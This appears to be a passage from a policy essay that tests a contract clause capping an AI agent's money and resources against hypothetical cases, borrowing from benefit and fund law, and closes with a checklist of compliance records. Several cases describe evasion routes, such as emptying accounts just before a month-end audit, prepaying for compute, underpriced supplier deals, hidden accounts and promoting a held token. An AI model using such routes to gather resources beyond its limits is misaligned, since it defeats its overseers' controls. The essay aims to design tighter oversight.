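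Ye and Tan's contracts end automatically when an agent exceeds a limit, which makes sense for consumption because total consumption never goes down. Holdings can fall back under a cap, so the clause freezes the agent instead. The daily charge starts immediately, because allowing a few days without a charge for every breach would let an agent repeatedly exceed the cap for two days at a time.

### A crypto token that doubles in price

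On day 10 the agent buys a crypto token, a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, for 900 dollars. The agent has no other money, goods or credit. On day 20 the token's price doubles, and on day 30 it is still worth 1,800 dollars.

The finding is a breach by 800 dollars, which is half right. The agent can spend 1,800 dollars, which the cap is meant to prevent, but neither the agent nor the deployer caused the breach, and a charge of 100 dollars a day penalizes them for a lucky gain. Valuing the token at cost, like the shop's goods, would remove the breach but create a worse problem, since a token that rose from 900 to 90,000 dollars would still count as 900.

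EU law on investment funds handles this better. A fund may put only a certain share of its money into any one company, and a rising share price can push it over that limit. Article 57 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) then requires the fund to prioritize correcting the excess when it sells, with due regard for its investors. Luxembourg's regulator separates "passive" from "active" breaches of a limit on funds' risk, and according to Elvinger Hoss' *UCITS* (2021), funds need not report the passive ones.

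The amendment would read, "If a published price alone takes the agent over a limit, the deployer has three days to remove the excess before the charge begins." The agent would have to sell about 44 percent of its tokens. The drawbacks are that the agent could hold 1,800 dollars for those three days and that an inspector would need some evidence of what caused the rise. An agent with a newsletter could recommend the token to its 4,000 subscribers and attribute the rise to luck, so the inspector would have to read its messages. Selling in a hurry may also fetch a poor price.

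### Money spent the day before the audit

Now the agent holds 5,000 dollars from day 1 until day 29, when it spends everything on advertising. At midnight on day 30 it has nothing, so it is found not to be in breach.

That defeats the purpose, because the agent had five times the permitted amount for four weeks. The Social Security Administration's *Resources determinations* (1987) would give the same result for SSI, because money that someone spends during a month drops out of the next count. This is reasonable for a benefit that depends on whether a person can pay for food and shelter now, but not for an agent that could have misused the money on day 12. Both rules would still count a simple exchange. If the agent had bought 5,000 dollars of goods, the goods would count at cost.

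Replacing "at midnight on the last day of each month" with "at any time" fixes the clause. The agent's highest balance was 5,000 dollars, so it exceeded the limit by 4,000, and the charge applies to every day it held the money. A monthly average, like the two-quarter average in the Wells Fargo order, would also catch this case, because the agent's average balance was about 4,667 dollars. But an agent that held 20,000 dollars for a single day would average 667 dollars, which is within the limit.

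The repair is more burdensome than any other change to the clause, because the deployer has to record the time of every transaction. The clause would also have to exclude mistaken payments that the agent returns within, say, a day.

### A payment for a promise

The agent pays a warehouse company $500 a week for four weeks, $2,000 in all. In return, the company promises to store and pack the shop's goods for ten months, starting next year. The agent has $900 before each payment and $400 after it, and can't get the money back.

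There is no breach, even if the limits apply at any time, because the valuation rule doesn't cover promises. Whether this result suits the clause's purpose depends on what was promised. Ten months of packing is ordinary business and hard to misuse. If the same 2,000 dollars had bought cloud computing that the agent could use at any time, the promise would be almost as useful as cash.

People subject to SSI's cap already know about paying in advance. SSI can withhold benefits for up to 36 months from someone who gives property away or sells it too cheaply. But the Social Security Administration's *Determining Fair Market Value* (2025) accepts a promise as full payment. In one of its examples, a buyer has agreed to provide nursing worth $3,000 but has not yet provided any, and the seller still counts as having received $3,000. According to legal training material from Stetson University, people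 can prepay for food, shelter and many other goods and services in this way.

The amendment would add: "Services that the agent has paid for and not yet received count at the price paid." The agent would then exceed the limit in the second week, and its counted total would be 2,400 dollars on the day of the last payment. *RetailBench* (2026), another simulated shop, already includes the value of pending orders in an agent's net worth. Using the price paid avoids having to estimate what a promise is worth, and it counts the payment in full even if the agent bought a worthless promise from a friend. The clause would need an end date, or money lost to a bankrupt supplier would count forever. SSI once had a rule that could serve as a model. For transfers before July 1988, it treated the value a person had given away as still theirs for 24 months.

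The clause would restrict honest shops somewhat, because an annual software subscription or a deposit with a supplier would use up part of the 1,000 dollars. The State of Maine's *Code of Maine Rules* avoids valuing promises by requiring fair value to arrive at or before the transfer, but a shop under that rule could hardly pay anyone in advance. AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid agency, is less strict. Its *Compensation Received for Transfers* generally requires personal care contracts to provide for payment at least monthly while the care continues. Exempting one month of prepaid service would be a similar compromise, and would reduce the agent's total by 200 dollars, to 2,200, which is still a breach.

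A friendly supplier could also sell computing worth 5,000 dollars for 50 dollars. The price would then be misleading, and the inspector would need a second opinion on the computing's value. Similarly, SSI staff must ask at least one knowledgeable local source besides the provider when they value services that nobody bought on the open market.

### Raising 50,000 dollars for a charity

Suppose the owner tells the agent to raise 50,000 dollars for a charity within a month, and donations go into an account that the agent runs. The agent breaches the limit once it has more than 1,000 dollars, and if it succeeds, it ends up 49,000 dollars over. The exemption for customers' deposits doesn't cover donations.

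The finding makes the task impossible, but it matches the purpose of the cap because the agent could send all the money elsewhere. The charity would still find this absurd, as the agent has done exactly what it was told and the money isn't for the shop.

Under the Social Security Administration's *Transactions Involving Agents* (2024), money that a helper holds for someone else counts as that person's for SSI, but the account's title has to show this. An account in the helper's name alone counts as the helper's. A title works for people because the law forbids the helper to spend the money and can punish one who does, but a title would not stop software from making a transfer.

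A better amendment would read, "An agent that collects money for someone else must have it paid directly into an account that the agent cannot transfer money from." The donations would then fall outside the control test, and the agent could follow the total through a read-only connection. Transferring the money to the charity once a day would not be enough, because 50,000 dollars in 30 days is about 1,667 dollars a day.

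The charity has to set up the account, a person has to approve refunds, and the agent has to pay for its campaign out of its own 1,000 dollars. Letting the deployer apply for a 50,000-dollar cap instead would be easier for everyone involved, but the agent would control the money for weeks, and other deployers would describe ordinary trading as charitable to qualify.

The same amendment would work for many tasks that involve earning money. Even under a low cap, an agent can earn any amount for its owner if customers pay into an account the agent can't reach, though it then can't reinvest the earnings.

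### "The agent shall not gain significant power"

Suppose the drafter deletes all eight parts and writes this sentence instead. Two assessors with the same records would each have to answer these questions, and could easily disagree:

- Is computing capacity a form of power? Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent with more of it can run larger swarms with more memory, but an assessor might see the shop's one rented GPU as office equipment.
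- How much is significant? The shop's 3,096 dollars is six times its starting money, and less than half of one month's rent for Luna's shop.
- Since when? An agent that received the login to 40,000 dollars of savings on its first day has gained nothing since.
- Does the agent have to use the power? It may have held an administrator's key for a month without touching it.
- Does it have to cause the gain? The crypto token doubled without any action by the agent.
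- Whose power counts? Each of 25 sub-agents may have only 900 dollars.
- Can a loss cancel a gain? An agent that spends 5,000 dollars on advertising becomes poorer and better known.
- Does success at the assigned task count? The charity has the 50,000 dollars, but the agent may have kept a list of everyone who gave.

On day 30, two assessors could disagree without either misreading the sentence. One could say that a small shop with a dozen accounts has no significant power, while the other could point to the sixfold growth and the three tier 4 credentials.

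The vague sentence covers cases that nobody thought to list, such as an agent that decides who can rent a flat in a small town, and a deployer can't avoid it by staying one dollar under a limit. Courts might make its meaning clearer over the years, but a deployer has to know now whether its agent may open another account.

SSI gets some of this flexibility while keeping a single test. After listing cash, shares, land and vehicles, it also counts anything else a person owns that "could be changed to cash and used for food or shelter". The model clause could similarly count "anything else that the agent can exchange for money at a published price", which would cover new kinds of assets but not new kinds of influence.

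### Records that prove compliance

The deployer has to collect evidence while the agent is running, because much of it is hard to reconstruct later, and has to read what it collects. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Public statement relating to enforcement action against Sarasin Funds Management (Ireland) Limited*, the firm had delegated its investment decisions to a manager who broke limits on how much a fund could put into a single investment. The firm remained responsible, but it had not consistently received the reports its own procedures required, and its controls for handling exceptions and escalating problems had failed.

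The checklist below covers the clause with all four amendments. Records from outsiders are the most convincing. A complete log of the agent's messages and connections is the best evidence that it has no hidden accounts.

| Record | What it has to show | Who else can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | Every agent, copy and sub-agent, its task, what started it, and when it ran | Model provider, from its bills |
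| List of accounts | Service, email address used, dates opened and closed | Each service |
| Payment records | Time and amount of every payment, and the combined balance after each one | Banks, payment processors, public blockchains |
| Stock and sales records | Cost of unsold goods | Suppliers |
| Credit terms | Unused credit on each card and supplier account | Card issuers, suppliers |
| Price record | Noon price of each crypto token and foreign currency, and when a price rise broke a limit | The named price source |
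| Contracts for prepaid services | Price paid, delivery dates, and how much has arrived | The provider, and a rival for the price |
| List of credentials | Permissions, tier, written approval for tier 4, date of cancellation | Issuers |
| Computing log | Rated capacity of each machine, hours used, and who asked for the work | Cloud provider |
| Money held for others | Statements for the labelled account, matched to refunds owed, and proof that the agent can't transfer donations | Banks, customers, charities |
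| Messages and outgoing connections | Any unlisted account, and anyone holding money on the agent's instructions | Usually nobody |
| Alert log | Time of each warning, who received it, and what they did | Usually nobody |
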